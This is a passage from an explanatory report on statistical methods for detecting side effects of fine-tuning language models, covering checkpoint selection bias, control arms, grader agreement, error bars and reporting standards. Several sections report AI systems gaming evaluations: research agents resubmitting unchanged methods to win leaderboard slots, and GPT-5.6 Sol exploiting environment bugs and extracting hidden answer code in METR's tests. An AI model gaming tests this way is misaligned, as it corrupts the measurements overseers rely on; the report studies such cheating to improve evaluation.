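A composite score that combines many tests still contains the noise from the small ones. Four of the methods that Sun and colleagues compare on a 1.5-billion-weight model have composite scores between 55.7 and 56.3. Solving one more of the 30 AIME problems would raise a method's composite score by about half a point, enough to move the second of those four into first place.

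An average over several capability tests can also hide a loss. In the experiments with rewritten examples, a third dataset, STAR-1, gave an average reasoning score of 40.7% in its original form and 44.1% after rewriting. Scores for some kinds of reasoning rose, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the largest test, fell from 11.0% to 7.6%. With 12,032 questions, that drop is about nine standard errors.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, robustness and governance separately instead of combining them into a single safety score. A team that still needs a composite score to make a decision should fix the weights in advance and publish the separate scores, so that readers with other priorities can apply their own weights.

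### Choosing among checkpoints

A training run usually leaves a team with several checkpoints to choose from, and the one with the best score has probably been lucky. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average exceed the true value by this much:

| Checkpoints compared | Average overestimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
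| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 2.6 |

When all the checkpoints answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score alike, so only the errors they don't share affect the choice. Suppose the flattery team compares ten checkpoints on its 50 maths questions, and any two of them disagree on 10% of the questions. The top-scoring checkpoint will then look about 5 points better than it is. A fine-tune that lowered maths accuracy by 5 points could seem not to have lowered it at all.

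Choosing the checkpoint with the best score still makes sense if the checkpoints really differ, but its real advantage is smaller than the measured one. If true accuracy varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of the ten will on average score 5.8 points above the mean, while its true accuracy will be about 1.6 points above the mean.

A team that picks the checkpoint that flatters users least, among those with acceptable maths scores, can overestimate its performance on both measures because it has selected for luck in both. Even if the team ignores maths when choosing, the maths score can be biased if its errors are correlated with those in the flattery score. The team can fix this by measuring the chosen checkpoint's gain and loss again on questions it didn't use to make the choice. It can use a small set of questions for choosing and save the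 large one for the final comparison.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this precaution for the gain but not for the loss in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each kind. The researchers chose the leading method that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and tested it with Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in the selection. They acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

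Some of the agents tried to exploit that bias. The researchers caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard.

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested every method on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. They rejected a method only if its 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. This rule is very lenient, because two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which here meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

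All ten selected methods passed, but they all lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 questions, the standard error of an unpaired difference can't exceed 5 points, so each of those five drops would be significant in an ordinary one-sided test. The ten results aren't independent, since they come from five models and the same 200 prompts, but together they are strong evidence that instruction following got worse. The true losses may be slightly larger than the reported ones, because the rule favored methods with lucky scores.

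Chen and colleagues say their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic was less careful in its summary of the study, writing that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". The reported capability scores come from the same 700 questions used to decide which methods could stay in the competition. A fresh set of instruction-following prompts, used only on the ten winners, would have given a much better estimate of any loss of capability that came with the safety gains.

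### Noise in a trade-off frontier

With many checkpoints, a team can plot safety against capability and mark the checkpoints that no other beats on both. These form the Pareto frontier, and every other checkpoint seems a poor choice.

A frontier always slopes downwards, because a checkpoint is excluded if another is safer and at least as capable. Noise alone can therefore make identical checkpoints appear to range from safe but weak to capable but unsafe. If ten checkpoints are identical and the errors in their two scores are independent, an average of 2.9 will lie on the frontier. With 150 checkpoints, the average is 5.6.

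Noise also pushes the frontier outwards, because checkpoints get onto it partly through luck. If a team tests 150 versions of its own method and five of a rival's, its own frontier will tend to look better even if the methods are equally good. Comparing the same number of versions on the same questions removes that advantage, but both frontiers will still look too good.

The team can repeat the joint resampling for all the checkpoints and count how often each one lies on the frontier. A checkpoint that lies on the frontier in 95% of the resamples is a much safer choice than one that does so in 40%. The team should then test the likely candidates on fresh questions and redraw the frontier from those scores alone. If the checkpoints differ by a single setting, such as the number of training steps, the team can also fit a smooth curve through all of them. The curve is less likely to exaggerate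 what the method can do, because it includes checkpoints that scored low by chance as well as those that scored high.

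## Checking whether the measure changed along with the model

Fresh questions and extra training runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the fine-tune has changed how well the score reflects the ability being tested. Suppose the script that marks the flattery team's maths test looks for a last line beginning with "Answer", and the fine-tuned model, which now writes more briefly, sometimes leaves that line out. If three of the four lost questions contain the right number in an ordinary sentence, the model has actually lost one question and gained one, and the net drop in its score comes entirely from the change in formatting. A test with 5,000 questions would only measure the effect of that change more precisely.

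Changes in the measure can affect a score much more than the side effects a team is looking for. In Singh's compression study, an answer-extraction filter raised one score from 0.232 to 0.566.

### A style fine-tune and its controls

After training the open model Qwen3.8-27B in its short, plain style, Han measured two behaviours the training had not targeted. One was social bias, measured with the Korean test KoBBQ. Its ambiguous questions ask which of two people did something when the text doesn't say, so the correct response is "unknown". The original model named someone in 18.6% of 8,139 such questions, and in 16.0% it named the person a stereotype would suggest.

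After the fine-tune, the rate of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points in three training runs. Han calculated an interval for each increase by resampling the 264 templates behind the questions, and only the first run's interval excluded zero.

Any fine-tuning on these prompts might have had the same effect. To test this, Han added control arms, extra training runs that keep the same prompts and settings and change only the answers the model learns from. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model answered ambiguous questions.

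| Training answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Ordinary long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Long answers, cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, with expressions of doubt kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers made the model answer less often, so the comparison with the original model understates the effect of the new style. The gap between the short, plain answers and the ordinary ones is 2.34 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.6 that accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. A *t* interval based on the runs goes from about 1.6 to 3.1, assuming their results are normally distributed with the same variance in both arms.

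The last two arms were meant to show which feature of the style was responsible, but neither did. Shortening the long answers also removed many of their expressions of doubt and clarifying questions, and the models trained on the shortened answers still wrote long ones. The runs in the last arm varied too much to support any conclusion. Han concludes only that the form of the training answers matters.

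### Answering more often

The rate of stereotyped answers, *S*, is the share of questions the model answers, *A*, multiplied by the share of those answers that are stereotyped, *L*. Han splits a change in *S* into two parts:

$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

Here *L*₀ is the stereotyped share before the fine-tune and *A*₁ is the answer rate after it. In the first run, *L*₀ was 86.2% and the answer rate rose by 1.34 points, so answering more often accounted for 1.15 points of the 1.24-point rise. When Han tested the same checkpoint on different hardware, it accounted for 1.13 points of a 1.14-point rise. In the other two runs it accounted for 69% and 85% of the rise, but those rises are too uncertain for the percentages to mean much.

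The equation holds for any model, so only the sizes of its two parts are evidence. The first part was large and the second small. A team that reported only the stereotyped share of answers would have found almost no change, even though users would have seen more stereotyped answers.

That share can also move in the wrong direction. Han gave the style-trained model further training to make it safer, with these results:

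| Response to the 8,139 ambiguous questions | Before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 6,519 | 7,416 |
| Stereotyped answer | 1,397 | 535 |
| Answer against the stereotype | 223 | 40 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 148 |
| Stereotyped share of readable answers | 86.2% | 93.0% |

After safety training, the model gave 862 fewer stereotyped answers, but the stereotyped share of its answers rose by almost 7 points. The shares before and after cover different sets of questions, because the training changed which ones the model answered. On the 564 questions that both versions answered, the share was 93.4% before and 92.9% after. That comparison leaves out every question the safety-trained model stopped answering, so it can't show the model's general tendency to give stereotyped answers.

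When a score covers only the questions a model answers, the answer rate also determines the sample size. On an English bias test, the original model abstained on 95.6% of ambiguous questions, and each version answered only 46 to 68 of them. Han calculates that the share of stereotyped answers would have to change by at least 25 percentage points for the test to detect it reliably.

The answer rate depends on the format of the test. Han had set a pass mark of 93% abstention for the safety-trained model. The model's abstention rate ranged from 92.6% to 93.2% across ten arrangements of the answer options, so it passed with only two of them.

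### Saying less

The other behaviour was risk disclosure. Han wrote 48 requests for investment guidance, 40 of which called for warnings under Korean industry rules, such as that investors may lose money. Two scripts searched the answers for these warnings, a strict one for wording close to the rules and a loose one for a wider range of phrases. The style fine-tune lowered the disclosure rate from 27.6% to 6.1% on the strict script and from 36.4% to 14.0% on the loose one, a drop of about 22 points on both.

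The fine-tune had also cut the length of a typical answer from at least 1,329 characters to 152, which left less room for warnings. Han first adjusted for length with a regression, which reversed the sign of the effect. But the fine-tune caused the change in length, so adjusting for it afterwards can remove part of the effect being measured. Han dropped that analysis and asked both versions of the model for answers of a given length, using a larger set of 192 prompts. The table shows the fine-tuned model's disclosure rate minus the original's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

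| Requested length | Loose script | Strict script |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 (−4.1 to +0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to +0.7) |
| 200 characters | +0.7 (−1.6 to +2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to +1.6) |
| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

With length fixed, most of the 22-point gap disappears, and 3 to 5 points remain at 400 characters or more. The longer targets are more informative, because if the original model also leaves out most warnings in a 100-character answer, there are few left for fine-tuning to remove. Han states that length is enough to reproduce most of the gap, but that the experiment does not prove length caused it.

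Users who don't ask for a particular length still get far fewer warnings, so a team should not treat the smaller gap as the true one. The fixed-length test shows that the model can still give most of the warnings it used to give, which suggests a remedy. Short answers can include the warnings too. Even at 100 characters, a version that Han trained to include them gave them about 60 points more often than the original model.

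Some of the disclosure results may have come from the wrong model, and no interval accounts for that possibility. Han's program recorded which model it was supposed to be testing but didn't check which one the server was running, and it reused the same local connection for different models. An earlier version of the paper said this check had been done. The current version corrects that and calls the results unverified on this point, although its closing note still implies that the check covered them. The median answer length differed about thirteenfold between model versions, which offers some reassurance because such a large difference would be unlikely if a single model had written all the answers.

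### Graders that suit one version better

The two scripts also agreed to different degrees on different models. Of the warnings that the loose script found, the strict script confirmed this many:

| Version | Found by the loose script | Confirmed by the strict script | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 166 | 112 | 0.67 |
| Style fine-tune | 64 | 28 | 0.44 |
| Trained to disclose | 434 | 428 | 0.99 |

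A team that checked its grader on one version's answers would learn little about how well it works on another's. In this case the choice of script hardly affects the drop in points, but the proportion of warnings lost is 78% with the strict script and 61% with the loose one.

Han suspected that answer length caused the disagreement, but agreement did not clearly depend on length within either the original or the style-trained model. Nobody has compared either script with human judgements, so the rates don't measure compliance with the rules. The study used one base model, one main bias test and at most three training runs per arm, and Han has not released the training data.

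### Lost ability that looks like misbehaviour

A model that agrees with a user's claim that 17 × 6 is 112 may be flattering the user, or it may have become worse at multiplying. A fine-tune that damages a model's ability can therefore raise a score meant to measure a behaviour such as flattery.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a study of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on 13 datasets that can cause it, with one training run per combination, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. For four of these (hallucination, flattery, deception and discrimination), they compared the model's answer with a reference answer, so a model that didn't know the answer could be scored as misbehaving. They therefore tested science, maths and instruction following separately, and flagged any model that lost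 more than 5 points on average while its behaviour got worse.

Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67 points of ability and had the largest rise in bad behaviour, 0.565 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability, 5.85 points, but its bad behaviour rose by only 0.217.

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. On the four behaviours with reference answers, the harmful data raised the score by 0.261 on average, while the controls' score fell by 0.023. Across all the fine-tunes, the loss of ability was only weakly correlated with the rise in bad behaviour.

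These averages are good evidence that lost ability explains little of the overall effect. They are less helpful for Ministral, which lost nearly 7 points of ability. The harmful fine-tunes lost only 1.36 points on average and the controls gained 0.14, so neither group shows what a loss as large as Ministral's would do. Better evidence is that Ministral's rate of abusive answers rose by 63 points. Avoiding abuse takes no special knowledge, so the rise is hard to explain by weaker maths. However, Ministral's share of coherent answers fell by 23 points, and the behaviour scores leave out incoherent answers, so they no longer cover the same set of answers. The stereotyped share in Han's study has much the same problem.

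The flattery team can separate ability from flattery by also asking each question without the user's false claim. It can then compare how often the two versions of the model accept the claim, counting only the questions that both answer correctly without it.

### Apparent gains in ability

Changes in behaviour can also look like gains in ability. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, then compared each prediction with what the model did. A model that always predicts "no change" scores 0.80 if 20% of its answers change. A fine-tune that reduced this to 5% would raise the score to 0.95 without making the model any better at predicting its own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues therefore also report how much each model's score exceeds that of the best constant guess, and a team should calculate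 that guess separately for each version of its model.

A model can also score higher by doing a different task from the one the user set. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to remove components associated with particular languages, and tested it on 250 school maths problems in each of eleven languages. The best-scoring setting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that was both correct and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%, so the model got worse for users who can't read the language it switched to.

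Punglia and colleagues then put the worked examples and the answer cue into Chinese without altering the activations. In nine other languages, this raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered the share of answers in the right language by 95 points. A similar gain in accuracy therefore doesn't require any change inside the model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different length limits.

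The length limit may also have contributed to the original gain. With no intervention, 79% of the answers in Telugu reached the 512-token limit. An answer that switches to English may need fewer tokens and so get to its conclusion before the limit.

Punglia and colleagues tried 37 settings, one of which kept nearly all answers in the right language and raised the share of fully correct answers by 1.6 points. They chose that setting and measured its gain on the same problems, and they say the gain needs confirmation on new ones.

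### When cheating decides the score

In the cases so far, a change in the model distorted a secondary measure, but a secondary property can also determine the primary score. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, met this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The primary measure was the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

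The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. That is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

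Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. The interval from 5 to 40 hours reflects only chance variation under the first assumption, and both other estimates lie outside it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

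In a comparison of two versions, the scoring rule can even determine whether the change looks good or bad. Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks, solves 20 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 12. After a fine-tune that discourages cheating, it solves 23 honestly, cheats on 1 and fails 16.

| How the team treats cheating | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 points |
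| Success | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Discarded | 62.5% | 59% | −3.5 |

More tasks would narrow the interval in each row, but the rows would still differ. The team should choose its rule before the test and publish the number of cheating attempts next to the score, so readers can apply a different rule.

### The checks in order

A team should plan the control arms first, because they need extra training runs. The flattery team could train the original model on the same prompts with ordinary answers. If maths scores fall just as much in the control runs, the cause is fine-tuning on those prompts rather than training against flattery. Three control runs would cost $900 of the team's $3,000 budget. If the team only wants to know whether to release its checkpoint, it can skip the control runs, because the loss would affect users whatever its cause.

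The fixed-length test requires new answers but no training. The team asks both versions for answers of the same length, ideally repeating this at two or more lengths that include each version's usual length. It then compares the versions by requested length rather than actual length. It should also count how many answers from each version reach the token limit.

The remaining checks mostly use answers the team already has. One is to report the answer rate separately from the content of the answers. Suppose the model got 40 maths questions right and 10 wrong before the fine-tune, and afterwards it got 37 right and 6 wrong and said it didn't know the other 7. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 80% to 74%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 80% to 86%. Whether the model got worse depends on how much more harmful a wrong answer is than no answer, and readers need all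 three counts to judge.

The next step is to add a second grader, preferably a person, because a second grading model can miss the same things as the first. The two grading models that Domingues and colleagues used had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.6 with a human, partly because the human marked a set with many deliberately difficult cases. Arawjo warns against running tests directly on a grading model's scores, even when the model agrees well with people. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was nearly perfect.

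Arawjo's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of human marks to estimate the grader's error and corrects the result for it. Suppose a grading model had produced the flattery counts, 90 of 200 answers before the fine-tune and 60 after. People then mark 40 answers from each version and find that the grader missed 1 flattering answer among the original model's 40 and 5 among the fine-tuned model's, perhaps because the new flattery is subtler. The corrected rates are

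$$45\% + \tfrac{1}{40} = 47.5\% \qquad\qquad 30\% + \tfrac{5}{40} = 42.5\%$$

so the improvement shrinks from 15 points to 5. Its standard error roughly doubles, to about 7 points, because it now includes the uncertainty in the correction. Marking more answers by hand would reduce it. Arawjo's software applies its minimum of 15 items to the human marks too.

Finally, someone should read the answers that changed, without knowing which version wrote each one, and note whether each change is a real mistake, a formatting problem, a refusal, a switch of language or an answer cut off by the limit. The flattery team has only five to read. A test with 1,550 questions and a flip rate of 10% would produce 155, or about five hours of reading at two minutes each. Reading can also show that a reasonable assumption is wrong. Han had considered counting all 148 unreadable answers as going against the stereotype,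 but the text showed that 42 of them contained a choice, and 34 of those choices were the stereotyped option.

If the reader finds a fault in the marking script, the team should fix it and re-mark every answer from both versions. Correcting only the four lost questions could raise only the fine-tuned model's score, even though the same fault may also have lowered the original model's score.

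## Reporting a result so that others can check it

The flattery team has to report its result to people who will never see the 50 answers. The usual report is a single sentence, such as "flattery fell by 15 points and capability was preserved". Readers cannot check the claim about capability, because the sentence doesn't include the scores, the number of questions or the margin.

### What a reader needs

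The team should give counts as well as percentages. A score of 74% could mean 37 of 50 or 370 of 500, and with the counts readers can calculate any interval they want. Counts also let readers notice missing answers and ask about them, for example if the team marked 50 answers from one version and 46 from the other.

Readers cannot check a comparison from the two totals alone. If the team reports only that correct answers fell from 40 to 37, the fine-tune could have lost three and gained none, or lost 13 and gained 10. The paired standard error could be anywhere from 3.4 to 9.6 points, and the one-sided p-value from 0.13 to 0.34. Readers can calculate both if the team reports four counts: 36 answers right both times, 4 lost, 1 gained and 9 wrong both times.

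A report should give the numbers of questions, repeats per question and training runs separately. "500 answers" could come from 500 questions asked once or from 50 asked ten times, and "three runs" could mean three trainings or three tests of one checkpoint. The caption of an error bar should state which sources of random variation the bar includes. In the earlier example with ten repeats, a bar that reflected only the variation between repeated answers to the same 50 questions would be almost five times too short for a claim about all similar questions.

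The team should report when it chose the margin and why. It should also list all 37 measures it took, 5 planned and 32 exploratory, because a reader who sees only the one that changed cannot account for the other 36.

The team should release a file with one row per question, containing both versions' answers and marks. Others can then re-mark the answers, group related questions or apply a different test. This can conflict with keeping a test secret. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that keeping questions private reduces the risk that models will train on them. Scale AI withholds the data from its 600-question chemistry test for that reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A file with only question numbers and marks would keep the text secret and still let others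 repeat the paired test, but they couldn't check the marking.

### What existing standards ask for

Anthropic summarises Miller's advice in five recommendations: report a standard error with each score, cluster related questions, reduce the noise in the answers, analyse paired differences, and calculate statistical power. For comparisons between two models, it recommends reporting the difference in their scores, the confidence interval for that difference, and the correlation between their question scores.

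Singh proposes five lines for any comparison between two similar models:

1. State a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate next to the net change.
4. Compare the number of questions with the number required.
5. Release the output for each question.

Authors who submit to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS fill in a checklist with an item on error bars. They are expected to state what source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may answer no to this item if they explain why.

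| A reader needs | Miller | Singh | NeurIPS item on error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | for planning | yes, with the number required | no |
| Number of repeats | recommends repeats | no | no |
| Number of training runs | no | no | only if the bars cover them |
| What the error bar covers | questions and answers | no | yes |
| Paired results | difference, interval, correlation | flips and net change | no |
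| Margin | no | yes, in advance | no |
| Every measure taken | no | no | no |
| Output for each question | no | yes | no |

A team could follow all three and still test 37 properties, report five and call the rest unchanged. It could also recommend a recipe after a single training run. The second gap is surprising in Singh's case, because he found in his own experiment that a new calibration sample could change which compression method performed best, yet none of the five lines covers the number of samples.

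Singh's comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on 1,000 GSM8K questions illustrates the standard. An ordinary report would give only the two accuracies, 74.28% and 73.70%. Without running a new experiment, Singh adds the 2-point margin, a 95% interval for AWQ's difference (from 2.24 points worse to 1.34 better), and the flips in each direction (9.12% and 8.54%). He also acknowledges that the test needed far more questions. His fuller version is still incomplete, because he recorded no equivalence verdict for this comparison and gave a 95% interval where the test requires a 90% one. The 90% interval would end close to a 2-point loss, so a reader can't guess the verdict.

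### The NIST draft

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to voluntary practices, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The last of the draft's three main sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST had apparently not finalised the guide by July, when NAAIMES built on it and still linked to the initial draft. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people to do things.

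Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's guidance on uncertainty. The draft names two sources of variation that add together: the random sampling of answers and the hypothetical sampling of test questions. It warns that an analysis may not account for other sources, such as prompt format. It advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider reporting results for each question as well as totals. The draft focuses on capabilities, though it says that many of its practices also suit other properties. Its two main sources do not include variation between training runs. That is reasonable for testing a finished model, but this variation is the largest uncertainty in many claims about training recipes.

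The Princeton researchers object that the draft lists the number of trials per question among the scoring settings and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeats to be a basic requirement because repeats also measure consistency, which they regard as a property in its own right. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models, with each task run five times, and call their findings preliminary.

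Their argument applies to side effects. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of its tasks and always fails the rest. After a fine-tune, it solves each task on 70% of attempts. Its average score is unchanged, but the share of tasks it solves five times out of five falls from 70% to 17%. Users who had learned which tasks to trust it with would notice the change, but one run before the fine-tune and one after could not reveal it.

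However, five runs give little information about any one task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five could have a true success rate of only 55%, so a team should report consistency over many tasks. The comment also recommends reporting how severe the failures were, since an average counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database. All the repeats it recommends are tests of the same model, not new training runs.

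The international NAAIMES guide is narrower than the NIST draft. It does not cover the interpretation of results or what it calls propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Tests of flattery, refusals and willingness to admit ignorance are propensity evaluations, so the guide's advice applies to the flattery team's maths test but not to its primary measure.

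McKinney and colleagues note that many medical journals now require authors to follow a reporting checklist, and that one such checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, covers studies of language models.

### What people report

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature, the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside reports filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers' reports filled in none.

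The study took its results from a community database, so some of the missing settings may be available elsewhere. It didn't count error bars or repeats, so it is evidence about reproducibility more than about uncertainty. The best evidence on uncertainty is still the review that found only 16% of benchmark articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates, together with Singh's audit of compression claims.

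In the same study, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A team that compares its own fine-tune with a published score for the original model could therefore mistake a difference in set-up for a side effect. It should test both versions itself and say that it did.

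Error bars have become more common, but many are hard to interpret. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo describes several recent examples that he came across, though he didn't survey the field systematically. Google DeepMind gave accuracy with standard errors. Scale AI gave a plus-or-minus figure labelled only as a "range" on its leaderboard. Anthropic labelled some of its bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which leaves unclear whether they show standard errors or intervals. Anthropic seems to have resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars leave out chance in the choice of problems and are too short for a claim about all similar problems. Only METR's chart of time horizons had clearly labelled 95% intervals, though Arawjo found them almost too faint to see. A conference post, *Why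 AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, also calls the adoption of such methods "uneven".

### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Arawjo complains that a bar of one standard error on either side contains the true value only about 68% of the time, while people read it as nearly certain. Readers also assume a difference is real when two such bars don't overlap, but for independent scores with equal standard errors, bars that just touch correspond to a two-sided p-value of 0.16. Arawjo wants developers to draw 95% intervals, which are about twice as long, and to label them.

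Anthropic recommends reporting the standard error next to each score, which readers can multiply by 1.96 to get the half-width of a 95% interval. Arawjo also wants the standard error in the text and objects only to drawing it. The NeurIPS checklist accepts bars of one standard error if the paper says what they are. With few trials, though, this way of getting an interval can fail. If an agent succeeds in every run, for example, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, so readers also need the counts.

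Longer bars have the opposite fault of hiding real differences, which made Chen and colleagues' rule for rejecting methods so lenient. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Pairing makes the problem much worse. At a correlation of 0.73, as in the flattery case, bars of one standard error that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.007, and 95% intervals still overlap even when the difference is five times its standard error. A team that drew a separate 95% interval for each version could dismiss a very clear loss because the intervals overlapped.

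For a side effect, the team should therefore draw one interval, for the paired difference, and mark zero and the margin on the same axis. Arawjo suggests fading the colour from the 95% limits out to the 99% and 99.9% limits, because readers tend to treat the end of a bar as a sharp boundary. In experiments by the visualisation researchers Correll and Gleicher, people drew more accurate conclusions from such gradients than from ordinary error bars.

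### The cost of repeated runs

Repeated trials take money and time. NAAIMES advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget when choosing how many questions and trials to run. It adds that nobody has settled whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. This is a serious concern for small outside evaluators and for anyone testing an agent that works for hours on each task.

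But teams can supply much of the information that readers lack at almost no cost. Singh wrote his fuller report from data he already had, and the flattery team could do the same. Running both versions through the 50 questions again, to estimate the noise in the answers, would cost the team $25. A team that can afford to repeat only part of a test can still report the spread on that part.

A team that can afford only one training run can say so in the report and limit its claim to the checkpoint that run produced.

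### What the software calculates

LM Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), a widely used program for running benchmarks, prints a standard error beside each score. This helps in judging one model's accuracy, but it is not the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores. Singh reports that Kübler and colleagues have added their one-sided McNemar test to evaluation software the field already uses.

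Two newer libraries work from a table with one row per answer. One of them, evalci by Chandrahas, prints the difference, a 95% interval, a paired p-value and the number of questions with a single command. It is designed to read lm-eval output directly, and it can also handle clusters, correct for multiple comparisons and calculate power.

The flattery team would have to adjust some of evalci's results. Its McNemar test matches that of a standard statistics library, which tests for changes in both directions, so it would give a p-value of 0.375 instead of the one-sided 0.19. Its interval comes from the bootstrap, which Arawjo found too narrow on small tests. Its quick power formula ignores pairing, so it would give about 6,500 questions to detect a 2-point drop from 80%, while a paired two-sided test at a 10% flip rate would need about 1,960. A slower simulation in evalci can account for the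 link between the models' scores. Chandrahas does not describe an equivalence test.

The other library, evalstats, chooses the interval and test automatically and can use human marks to correct a grading model's scores. It also corrects comparisons between several models and, if the table contains repeats, reports how much the score on each question varied between them. Arawjo built it because most tools for small evaluations give no measure of uncertainty. His own earlier program, ChainForge, for example, draws bar charts without error bars. He also says that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask for confidence intervals in their guidelines, but that such guidance often doesn't recommend a method.

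The team has to write down the margin, the date of the plan, the number of training runs behind a checkpoint and the measures it left out, because a table of answers does not contain them.

### The flattery team's report

The usual version would be "flattery fell by 15 points and capability was preserved". From the same invented study, the team could report this instead:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
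| Models | The original and one fine-tuned checkpoint, from one training run. The claims cover this checkpoint only. |
| Flattery (primary) | The model agreed with a false belief in 90 of 200 prompts before and 60 after, a fall of 15 points (95% interval 8 to 22). |
| Maths test | 50 questions, one answer from each version, same server and settings. |
| Maths results | 40 right before, 37 after: 36 right both times, 4 lost, 1 gained, 9 wrong both times. |
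| Change in maths | A loss of 6 points (95% interval from a loss of 16 to a gain of 4; one-sided exact p = 0.19). The interval is paired and covers the choice of questions and the variation in answers. |
| Margin | A loss of 2 points, fixed before the test, because staff can correct 200 more mistakes in 10,000 answers a day. |
| Verdict on maths | Undecided. The data rule out only losses above 14 points. Testing the margin would take about 1,550 questions. |
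| Other planned measures | After Holm's correction, refusals of harmless requests (p = 0.004) and admitting ignorance (p = 0.012) got worse. Coding (p = 0.020) and translation (p = 0.045) showed no significant loss, but neither met its margin. |
| Exploratory measures | 32, all listed in the results file. |
| Marking | A script marked the maths. A person who did not know which version wrote which answer read the five that changed and found no marking errors. |
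| Outputs | The results file gives every question, answer and mark. |

If an abstract has room for only one sentence about maths, the team could write, "Correct answers fell from 40 to 37 of 50, and the test was too small to rule out a loss of up to 14 points."
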